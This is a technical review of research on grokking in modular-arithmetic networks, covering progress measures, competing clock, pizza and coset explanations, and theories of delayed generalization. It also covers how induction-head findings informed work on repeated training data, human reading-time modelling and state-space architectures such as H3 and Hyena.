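The steady rise in excluded loss before the jump in test performance is strong evidence that the network built its general solution gradually. Beren Millidge had suggested in 2022 that a network that has fitted its training data drifts at random among equally good settings of its weights until it reaches one that generalizes. The training and test loss curves could not distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

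However, the phases overlap. Restricted loss began to fall before test loss did, but its curve also bent when grokking began. It kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was still improving while the memorized answers were disappearing. Excluded loss is better evidence that progress was gradual.

The sum of squared weights also fell throughout circuit formation. It takes one line of code to compute and requires no knowledge of the circuit, so researchers could have used it to see that something was changing while the loss curves were flat. But they couldn't have concluded from it that a circuit was forming, because the weights could also shrink if the network were merely storing the same answers more compactly.

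The total size of the weights doesn't reveal hidden progress on every task either. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers are both even or both odd. They selected runs in which the network generalized at least 5,000 epochs after fitting the training data. During that interval, the size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting value, and began a sustained fall only around the time test loss improved.

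### Why weight decay and scarce data matter

A network with perfect training accuracy keeps changing because its loss never reaches zero. It never gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1, so training can always reduce the loss a little more by making the weights larger, while weight decay shrinks them. Once these two pressures balance, training favours any change that achieves the same loss with smaller weights.

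Nanda and colleagues suggest that this drives the switch from memorization to the circuit. Memorizing each extra training pair takes more weight, but the circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, the circuit needs less weight than memorization. Memorization still comes first because, unlike the circuit, it doesn't require several parts to develop together. They offered this explanation as speculation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) later developed a similar idea into a theory with testable predictions.

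The results for different amounts of data fit the explanation. Networks trained on 10 or 20% of the pairs still hadn't generalized after 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30 to 50% grokked, and they did so sooner with more data. With 60% or more, they generalized immediately. For addition modulo 53, which has far fewer pairs to memorize, networks with the usual weight decay of 1 never generalized, but networks with a weight decay of 5 did.

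The paper contradicts itself on how weight decay affects the speed of grokking. Its main text, its appendix and the relevant figure caption all say that less weight decay makes grokking slower, but the epoch counts in the appendix show the weakest setting grokking fastest. The counts are probably matched to the wrong settings, so they aren't reliable enough to cite.

Later work on modular addition supports the view that weight decay drives the hidden progress. Lin and Wang took networks that had fitted their training data but not yet generalized, changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, and then restored it. They repeated this thousands of times, starting at different points before generalization. Early changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. Later, but while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases in weight decay brought generalization forward by more,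 and larger decreases delayed it by more. Because this experiment intervenes on training, it is better evidence than the fact that the weights shrink as the hidden progress occurs.

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. This seems to conflict with the most famous example from 2022, a network that learned division without weight decay after nearly a million updates. Nanda and colleagues mention, as a possible explanation, that brief instabilities in the training method can restrain the weights indirectly. The 2022 run was also 25 times as long as the main addition run.

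Scarce data may explain why a network groks instead of showing the sudden jump seen with induction heads. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to continue repeated stretches of random tokens, a task that requires induction heads. With fresh data at every step, training loss and test loss dropped abruptly together. When they trained the network on only 512 examples, it memorized them first and grokked later. They saw the same contrast when they trained a network to add five-digit numbers. On this view, the circuit is slow to start and then forms quickly in both cases, and grokking occurs if the dataset is also small enough for the network to memorize in the meantime.

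### Whether the measures work only in hindsight

The main objection to these measures is that researchers can compute them only after training has finished. The key frequencies differ from run to run, so researchers cannot tell which five to keep until the network has learned them. Barez and colleagues find this reliance on hindsight in nearly all such evidence, although they call grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

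Some of the results are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose the key frequencies knowing that the finished network depends on them. Restricted loss was therefore bound to fall, since an untrained network can't add and the trained one adds using those frequencies. Only the timing could have been a surprise, so it matters that excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped.

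Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that avoids part of the problem. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn, rather than all the key frequencies at once, and takes the highest resulting loss. They report that its curves look broadly similar. This version can be computed during training, before anyone knows which frequencies the network will use. It still relies on knowing that networks add using waves, which the researchers had to learn from a finished network, but only once. They didn't use it to forecast a new run, so they haven't shown that it can do so in practice.

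The measures are also tied to one task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) raises the same concern, then adapts both losses to networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. The same phases appeared, but they partly overlapped. The adapted measure was much less useful on the task of matching even and odd numbers, where Lin and Wang found that restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, after thousands of epochs. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that need no analysis of the task, but says they are harder to interpret.

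Nanda and colleagues concede that even a suitable measure doesn't predict when the network will generalize. In all five runs, the network finished memorizing around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each.

Predicting whether a network will generalize at all may be easier. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never grok, and that its loss and accuracy don't distinguish the two cases. Excluded loss might distinguish them. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, it memorized its training pairs as usual, but its excluded loss never rose and it never generalized. They show only one such run, and turning off weight decay could have changed other things too. Still, at epoch 5,000, that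 network's loss and accuracy curves would have looked much like those of a network about halfway to learning to add.

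## Whether later studies upheld the account of grokking

The 2023 account of grokking makes two claims, either of which could be wrong while the other holds. The first is that the trained network adds numbers by treating them as angles. The second is that test performance jumps late in training because the network builds its addition circuit gradually and only then discards its memorized answers. Later researchers found that the angle-based algorithm is one of several that networks learn, and most theories of why the jump comes late make little use of it.

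### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, because it adds two numbers the way an hour hand does. The clock has to multiply waves, and Nanda and colleagues' network did part of this multiplication in its attention heads. To see what happens when the heads cannot do this, Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and in the other every head gave all tokens the same fixed weight. The network with fixed attention also learned to add, and its number vectors lay on circles too, but it used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

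The pizza algorithm averages the two number vectors. On a twelve-hour clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2, and 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30°, directly across the centre from 210°, and doubling 30° also gives 60°. Every pair that adds up to 2 modulo 12 has its midpoint on the line through these two directions. The network therefore only has to identify the line nearest the midpoint, and the region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

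In symbols, if the two numbers have angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average of their cosines is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta) = \cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

and the sines follow the same pattern. The midpoint encodes half the summed angle, so the network still has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Absolute values are easy for an MLP made of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The score for an answer with angle $\gamma$ is then approximately

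$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 4 + 10 = 2 and 5 + 11 = 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza method can't tell their sums apart using a single circle. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks make up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

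Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify the algorithm:

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the scores' response to changes in either number's vector | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance (low if the right answer's score depends on the difference between the numbers) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

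With only one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. When the researchers isolated a circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

### What decides between them

The researchers then trained networks with attention part-way between fixed and ordinary. If $M$ contains a head's learned attention weights and $J$ is a table of ones, they used

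$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

with $\alpha$ (now a setting, not an angle) anywhere from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks switched at a higher $\alpha$. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its MLP more capable but helps attention less, since a head still gives each token a single weight. Some networks seem to run a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

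This doesn't overturn the analysis of the 2023 network, which had ordinary attention, but it means we can't tell from circles in the number vectors how a network combines them. Restricted loss would probably still fall in a pizza network, because the clock formula explains most of its scores, but it would miss the part of the scores that depends on the difference between the two numbers.

Many networks failed the test for circles, which is a more serious problem for the generality of the 2023 account. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the networks that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The test is strict, requiring the four largest patterns in the number vectors to be almost perfect waves on average. A network that fails it may therefore still use waves. Even so, these results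 are hard to reconcile with the impression from the 2023 paper that every network that generalizes under weight decay finds much the same solution.

### Two explanations of how networks combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them, where every combination can be undone. *A Toy Model of Universality*, which Chan and Nanda wrote with Bilal Chughtai, argues that the clock is a special case of a method that works for any finite group. Its main example is the group of 120 permutations (reorderings) of five objects, where the result of combining two permutations can depend on which comes first.

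The method relies on a representation, which assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. According to the paper, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is the right answer, the three matrices cancel to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in the plane and each frequency is a different representation. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$, so the formula gives twice the clock's score.

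In the main network, scores built from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance. Keeping only those scores lowered the loss by 70%, while removing them raised it well above the level of guessing. The paper reports similar results for seven groups. However, 50 networks trained with different random seeds differed in which representations they learned and how many. The paper calls this weak universality, meaning that the networks all learn the same method but it is hard to predict which version of it each will learn. The key frequencies in modular addition vary in the same way.

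In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task but found no sign that it stored or multiplied matrices. The one exception was a simple representation that only records whether a permutation is even or odd.

They found neurons that each test one fact about the answer. Suppose the network applies the right-hand permutation first, and this moves item 5 to position $i$. The left-hand permutation then moves whatever is in position $j$ to position 1. Item 5 ends up in position 1 only if $i$ and $j$ are equal. In their example, a neuron adds two numbers, one for each permutation:

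| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number added for $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the positions match. If the neuron is active, item 5 is not in position 1, and the network can favour answers that put it elsewhere. The 25 combinations of item and position are enough to identify any permutation. The permutations that put item 5 in position 1 form a coset, and Stander and colleagues also found neurons for many other kinds of coset.

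In their most distinctive test, Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU in trained networks with an absolute value. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for a negative sum, so it misses half of the mismatches, and the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed. If the coset account is right, the absolute value should lower the loss, because every mismatch then produces a signal. The average loss over 128 networks fell from about 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that. Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account gave no reason to expect this.

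### Checking explanations with guarantees

Both teams had evidence from ablations and believed they had explained the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each explanation left out a good deal.

Their test turns an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy. Running every input gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should let the program prove a minimum with less computation. Where the explanation is vague, the program has to assume the worst case, and the guarantee becomes useless. For 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. The matrix explanation didn't yield a useful guarantee either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

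Wu and colleagues propose that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For permutations of four objects, for example, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. A neuron that measures how far one of these vectors points in a fixed direction uses a single representation and also takes the same value across a coset. So the two earlier papers each described real properties of the same neurons.

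This account also explains why networks learn one representation of the permutations of five objects far more often than another whose matrices are the same size. Wu and colleagues calculate that the smallest set of vectors has five members for the more common representation and ten for the other. The circuit needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so the more common representation takes at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

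The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and computing the guarantee took about a third of the time needed to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the researchers found that many of those did not match the explanation.

They also repeated the interventions from the coset paper on a network where the coset explanation can't be true, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Although a failed intervention can count strongly against an explanation, a successful one is weaker support than it seems, because a different mechanism may respond in the same way. The same caution applies to the 2023 ablations, which show that the addition network depends on its key frequencies, because a pizza network depends on its frequencies too.

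### One description for all the adding networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks with no attention all carry out versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

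A wave can provide this kind of clue. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 gives the same value to all numbers that have the same remainder when divided by 6, which form a coset. Since 67 is prime, numbers modulo 67 can't be grouped exactly this way, but a neuron with frequency 11 behaves almost identically. It responds to numbers that are close together when arranged around that frequency's circle, a group that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each approximate coset contains many wrong answers, but different frequencies group the numbers differently, so the right answer gets the most support.

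They also estimate how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random and adds up their cosines, the right answer scores $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, every wrong answer trails it by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For addition modulo 113, four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead greater than 10% of the top score. Squaring the modulus would only double this number. McCracken and colleagues report that the networks from 2023 used three to eight frequencies, and the formula gives a plausible reason why they needed so few of the 56 available.

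The researchers tested the description on networks with one to four layers. In many of these networks, accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced each first-layer neuron with a single wave for each input number. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in the sum of the two numbers. This suggests that waves are more widespread than the strict test for circles implied. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned number vectors use every available frequency, but adding learned vectors or another layer reduces this to a handful, for reasons that remain unexplained.

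The unified account covers both the clock and the pizza only because it leaves open how a network combines the two numbers, which is where they differ. It keeps the 2023 claim that a few frequencies together identify the right answer, though each alone cannot rule out some wrong ones. The evidence for this claim covers only modular addition. McCracken and colleagues extend it to permutations based on the coset paper, and conjecture that it holds for all other groups.

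### Why a network would abandon memorized answers

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by the efficiency of circuits, meaning how large a score a circuit can produce from weights of a given size. With weight decay, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. When two circuits both fit the training examples, training therefore shifts weight from the less efficient one to the more efficient one.

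To check that this is enough to produce grokking, they built a simulation out of two lookup tables. The general table had the right answer for every input, and the other was right on the training examples but confidently wrong elsewhere. Training could adjust only how strongly each table counted. Each strength was a product of two numbers, so the researchers could slow its growth by starting one of them close to zero. Grokking appeared when the general table was more efficient and grew more slowly than the other. Test loss never fell if the general table was less efficient, and it fell together with training loss if both tables grew at the same speed. The simulation has no waves or angles, so the explanation doesn't depend on how a network adds.

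Since only the memorizing circuit needs more weight as the training set grows, there should be a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived two new behaviours from this and then demonstrated both:

- **Ungrokking:** a network that has already generalized goes back to memorizing if training continues on a dataset well below the critical size.
- **Semi-grokking:** a network trained close to the critical size improves late, but only part of the way. In one case it reached 83% test accuracy.

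Ungrokking is especially good evidence for the theory. Networks often forget old tasks when they train on new examples, but the theory predicts forgetting even if researchers only remove examples from the training data. As far as Varma and colleagues know, nobody had reported this behaviour before.

One of their predictions, that the critical size depends on the presence of weight decay but not on its strength, is difficult to reconcile with an earlier result. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on addition modulo 53 generalized with a weight decay of 5 but not with a weight decay of 1. The prediction and the result are consistent only if the networks with weaker decay would have generalized eventually.

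### Delays that weight decay does not explain

Barak and colleagues proposed a theory of hidden progress in 2022, before anyone published the addition circuit. They studied sparse parity, in which a network is given a string of bits and must determine whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops. They showed mathematically that the training signal differs slightly at the secret positions from the start of training, so training gradually amplifies the right solution. A measure based on how far the weights had moved rose during the plateau, as the theory predicted. The theory explains why a useful solution can take a long time to show in the loss, but it doesn't by itself explain why a network would fit its training data long before it generalizes.

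In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attribute that gap to a change in how the network learns. At first, training is "lazy", meaning the network keeps roughly the internal features it started with and only changes how it weights them. This can fit the training examples even if the features suit the task badly. Later, training becomes "rich" and the features themselves change. The researchers trained a two-layer network without weight decay to reproduce a polynomial, and it still grokked, so weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in general, even if it drives grokking in the usual addition networks. They could also control the delay by rescaling the network's output, which sets how lazy training is at the start.

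Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) produced the same kind of jump in test accuracy without a neural network, in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*. They used a kernel machine, a classical method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. After each fit, they measured which combinations of inputs affected the predictions most and gave those more influence in the next round. Training loss was zero in every round, but test accuracy on modular arithmetic went from near zero to perfect after several rounds.

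In the table of influences that the kernel machine learned, each entry depended only on the difference between two numbers, wrapped round at the modulus. Waves are the natural components of any table like this. Mallinar and colleagues argue theoretically that the method ends up carrying out the algorithm described in 2023, and they found the same structure in neural networks. Their work supports the 2023 description of the solution, but it also shows that neither neural networks nor gradient descent is needed for the jump.

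Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why networks without weight decay often fail to grok. After a network has fitted its training data, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up all its scores without changing any answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score is about 17 higher than the others, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, so the example has zero loss and stops contributing to training. When the researchers replaced the exponential used to turn scores into probabilities with a function that grows more slowly, networks generalized without weight decay. Removing the part of each update that only scales up the weights also led to fast generalization. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue.

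### A theory that starts from the waves

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to derive how training produces the wave-like neurons found in trained networks. They use a network with one hidden layer and no attention.

Before training, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of waves at every frequency. For each frequency, let $\phi$ be the phase (the sideways shift) of the wave in the neuron's input weights and $\psi$ the phase in its output weights. In trained networks, $\psi$ is always twice $\phi$. The misalignment at the start is

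$$D = 2\phi - \psi$$

He and colleagues show that $\cos D$ governs how fast a wave grows and $\sin D$ governs how fast its phase turns towards alignment. A wave that starts out well aligned can grow immediately, and because larger waves grow faster, a small early lead soon widens. The frequency that starts with the best combination of size and alignment comes to dominate the neuron. Their proofs cover the early part of training, with small initial weights and neurons that square their input.

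If the neurons' frequencies and phases are evenly spread, their errors then almost entirely cancel, leaving a high score for the right answer $x+y$ and two false peaks, half as high, at $2x$ and $2y$. For 3 + 4 modulo 23, the network would give 7 the highest score, and 6 and 8 about half that score. The false peaks come from the same kind of factor that makes the pizza algorithm fail on opposite numbers.

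This theory may answer the complaint that the key frequencies are known only in hindsight, since a neuron's frequency depends on its starting weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* had already raised the possibility of predicting a network's features before training. But the main network in the 2026 study has 512 neurons for addition modulo 23 and uses all 11 frequencies, so there is no smaller set to predict. Nobody can yet use the theory to predict the 2023 network's five frequencies from its starting weights, because that network has attention and learned number vectors.

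The proofs also assume that the network trains on every possible pair, which leaves no unseen pairs on which generalization could be delayed. He and colleagues studied grokking in separate experiments, training on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. They describe a memorization stage followed by two generalization stages. During memorization, many frequencies grow within each neuron, and the mixture fits the training data. Test loss then drops sharply as weight decay removes all but the leading frequency in each neuron. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

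These stages differ from the 2023 ones. The total size of the weights was still growing during the sharp drop in test loss, whereas in the 2023 run it had been shrinking since the end of memorization. The general solution also seems to emerge from the memorizing one inside the same neurons, instead of growing beside it as a separate circuit. The three phases from 2023 may therefore be specific to that kind of network. The new measures are easier to use during training because they don't require knowing in advance which frequencies the network will end up relying on. They track how concentrated each neuron is on one frequency and how well its phases align.

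### Whether the measures explained the delay

Restricted and excluded loss helped describe the stages of grokking by showing steady progress while the test loss was flat. But they don't explain why the circuit forms slowly or why the network stops using a method that already works on its training data, and they don't predict how long either will take. For the usual addition networks, circuit efficiency is the best-supported explanation of why the network switches methods, because it predicted new behaviour and later experiments confirmed that changing weight decay partway through training shifts the jump in test performance.

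Varma and colleagues credit an appendix of the 2023 paper with the idea behind their theory, that memorizing and general circuits compete, so their theory is not independent of that paper. It does not need the trigonometry, however. The 2026 theory depends on the circuit most directly because it tries to derive the waves that earlier researchers had found. Mallinar and colleagues needed the circuit to recognize what their kernel machine had learned, but not to produce the jump. The theories of lazy training and numerical failure can be understood without knowing how the finished network adds.

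## What designers of models and training data took from induction heads

Induction heads form in the kind of language model that companies train and sell, so developers could use the 2022 findings more directly than those about the modular-addition circuit. Some later researchers credit induction heads for an idea, but others reached similar ideas in other ways, so a resemblance alone doesn't show that interpretability research changed what anyone built.

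### Repeated text and the loss of copying

Large text datasets contain many duplicates, because filters miss some and because developers sometimes repeat text they consider especially good. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) measured how much this repetition harms a model. The team worked at Anthropic and included several people who had worked on the induction-head paper. They trained each of their transformers on 100 billion tokens. In a typical run, the model saw 90% of this text only once, and the other 10% was a small sample repeated many times.

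A moderate number of repetitions did the most harm. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did almost as badly on new text as one with 340 million. (The paper's abstract gives 400 million.)

The researchers suggest that memorizing the sample lowers the training loss even if it ruins much of the model. By their rough figures, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, a model half that size has a loss of 2.2, and memorized text has a loss of zero. If memorizing the repeated tenth of the data uses up half of the larger model's capacity, its average training loss is

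$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

which is slightly better than 2.0. If the sample is larger and repeats only a few times, the model can't memorize it. If it is tiny and repeats thousands of times, memorizing it takes up little capacity.

To find out which abilities suffered, Hernandez and colleagues gave the models the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book 11 times in a row, which a model can predict well by copying. They expressed each result as an effective size, meaning the size of an undamaged model that would do equally well. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repetitions, effective size fell by a factor of up to 3 on the copying test, but by no more than 1.15 on ordinary text. Judged by prefix-matching scores, it fell by a factor of 1.47 on average. (The paper also gives this as a 32% reduction, which agrees, but another passage says a factor of 2.)

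It is less clear that damage to induction heads caused the loss of copying. Copying suffered disproportionately whatever share of the data was repeated text, but prefix matching did so only when that share was small. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, also became worse at copying. In the last three appearances of "Potters", a one-layer model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while one trained on repeated text gave it less than 4%. In two-layer models, the probability of "ley" in "unDursleyish" was 68% after training on unique text and 0.4% after training on repeated text. The team checked whether the two-layer model's induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, but found no clear evidence for either.

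This work gave developers a practical warning sign, the training loss on the repeated text, which they can track separately without looking inside the model. The harm peaks at about the point where that loss approaches zero. Induction heads gave researchers a reason to test copying, and those tests showed that the damage was uneven.

Hernandez and colleagues also present their result as a link between two levels of explanation, scaling laws and circuits. Olsson and colleagues had compared scaling laws to thermodynamics, which relates temperature and pressure without following individual particles, and the study of circuits to the physics of those particles. They knew of no connection between the two levels before induction heads. The later paper's most useful finding for developers is probably still about scaling, though. Extrapolating from their results, Hernandez and colleagues warn that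 training on the same text just twice could harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. That forecast assumes only 100 billion tokens of training, and they expect the longer training that large models usually get to reduce the harm.

### Why models become worse at predicting reading times

Psychologists use language models to study reading, because people spend longer on words that are hard to predict. Early in training, a model's probabilities become better at predicting how long people spend on each word. Later they stop improving or become worse, although the model is still getting better at predicting text. Earlier researchers had found that this change comes at about 2 billion tokens of training.

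Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the reversal comes with the phase change rather than at a fixed number of tokens. They identified the phase change by a rise in prefix-matching scores and the appearance of heads that follow grammatical relations. They trained small models with different batch sizes, which moves the phase change. The point of best fit to human reading moved with it, over a range from tens of millions of tokens to about 2 billion. This held for three of the four sets of reading data. The fourth has known errors, which may be why it differed.

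This is good evidence about timing, but it doesn't show that induction heads in particular are responsible. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, also began to fit human reading less well, though a model with no attention layers did not. Removing heads one at a time gave inconsistent results. In one small Pythia model, removing heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to improve the fit to one set of reading data, with a correlation of 0.7. In the GPT-2 models the relationship was mostly reversed, and none of the correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

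Aoyama and Wilcox then tried to stop the heads from forming by adding a penalty to the training loss of two-layer models:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in M(i)} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, $M(i)$ is the set of tokens that the researchers want the heads to ignore, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To suppress copying, they used repeated random sequences and penalized attention to the tokens that induction would predict. This reduced the prefix-matching score almost to zero, but it improved the fit to some of the reading data and worsened the fit to others. Penalizing attention along grammatical relations worked better.

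Anyone who wants a model of human reading has reason to look for the best checkpoint near the phase change. The prefix-matching score helps locate it, but induction heads are probably not the main reason later checkpoints are worse.

### A test that shaped a new kind of layer

The clearest influence on architecture came from attempts to replace attention. A transformer has to store keys and values for every earlier token, so its stored context grows with the text, and the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. In the basic version, the state $x_i$ and the output $y_i$ at token $i$ are

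$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the input and the model learns the four matrices. This is cheaper for long texts, but in 2022 such models were still worse than transformers at language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tasks to find out what state space models were missing. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and must answer "2". The paper cites the 2022 induction-head work for the claim that the ability to solve tasks like these accounts for most in-context learning in transformers.

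Despite its name, the induction-head task is less like what induction heads do than associative recall is. An induction head works with any repeated token, but this task always uses the same marker, so a model could pass by remembering only what came after that marker.

The researchers tested two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, and their new layer, H3. The accuracies below are for two-layer models. The last column gives the perplexity of 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters after training on 50 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

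| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens from different places in the text. They built H3 to do both. One part of the layer shifts its contents along by one place at each step, so the previous token is still available when the next one arrives. Another part retains information over the whole text. The layer compares tokens by multiplying the signals together.

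A simplified version shows how this solves associative recall. Each token has a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, as in attention, but the layer pairs each value with the key of the token before it and adds the result to a running table $S$:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + k_{i-1} v_i^{\top}, \qquad o_i = S_i^{\top} q_i$$

When the layer reaches "2" in the example, it stores the value of "2" under the key of "a". It also stores "c" under "2", "4" under "c", and so on. At the final "a", the query matches only the key of the first "a", so the output $o_i$ is the value of "2". If the keys are not completely distinct, the output also contains some of the other values. This becomes harder to avoid as the number of pairs grows, because the table has a fixed size.

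The smeared keys in the 2022 experiment made the same pairing, but the likeness may be a coincidence. Fu and colleagues describe H3 as loosely inspired by linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute. The induction-head work most clearly influenced their choice of tests.

H3 closed about nine tenths of the perplexity gap between S4D and the transformer. This supports the idea that recall was a large part of what state-space models lacked. But the two recall tests didn't rank the older designs correctly, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests and better on real text.

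Replacing two of H3's 12 layers with attention lowered its perplexity to 19.6, better than the transformer's. The same change to Gated State Spaces gave 19.8, even though that design had almost completely failed the induction-head task. Designers who keep a little attention therefore gain much less from H3's special layer. Fu and colleagues trained H3 models with two attention layers and up to 2.7 billion parameters. The 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

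### Recall tests before and after induction heads

Associative recall is much older than the work on induction heads. *Zoology* (2023) recounts that researchers were building networks to store and retrieve associations by 1969. Between 2014 and 2017, several groups tested networks on an artificial task very similar to the one used for H3, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for the task. However, *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) credits the 2022 induction-head paper with introducing it.

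Architecture designers could have tested their models on associative recall without knowing about induction heads, but the 2022 result gave them a stronger reason to think that success on such a simple test would carry over to language. *Zoology* uses the term "mechanistic design" for designing new networks based on explanations of how existing ones work.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) applies this approach to Hyena, a design that replaces attention with long convolutions (weighted sums over earlier tokens). Hyena's recall accuracy was 100% with vocabularies of 10 or 20 symbols, 98% with 30 and 85% with 40. Across designs, better recall correlated with lower loss on a large text dataset after 5 billion tokens of training. The paper suggests that quick experiments on one- or two-layer models might eventually predict performance at scale. That would save designers a great deal of compute, but the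 evidence so far is a correlation.

A single Hyena layer could also solve the recall task, but the researchers left explaining how for later. They could use the test to improve a design without understanding how the layer solved it.
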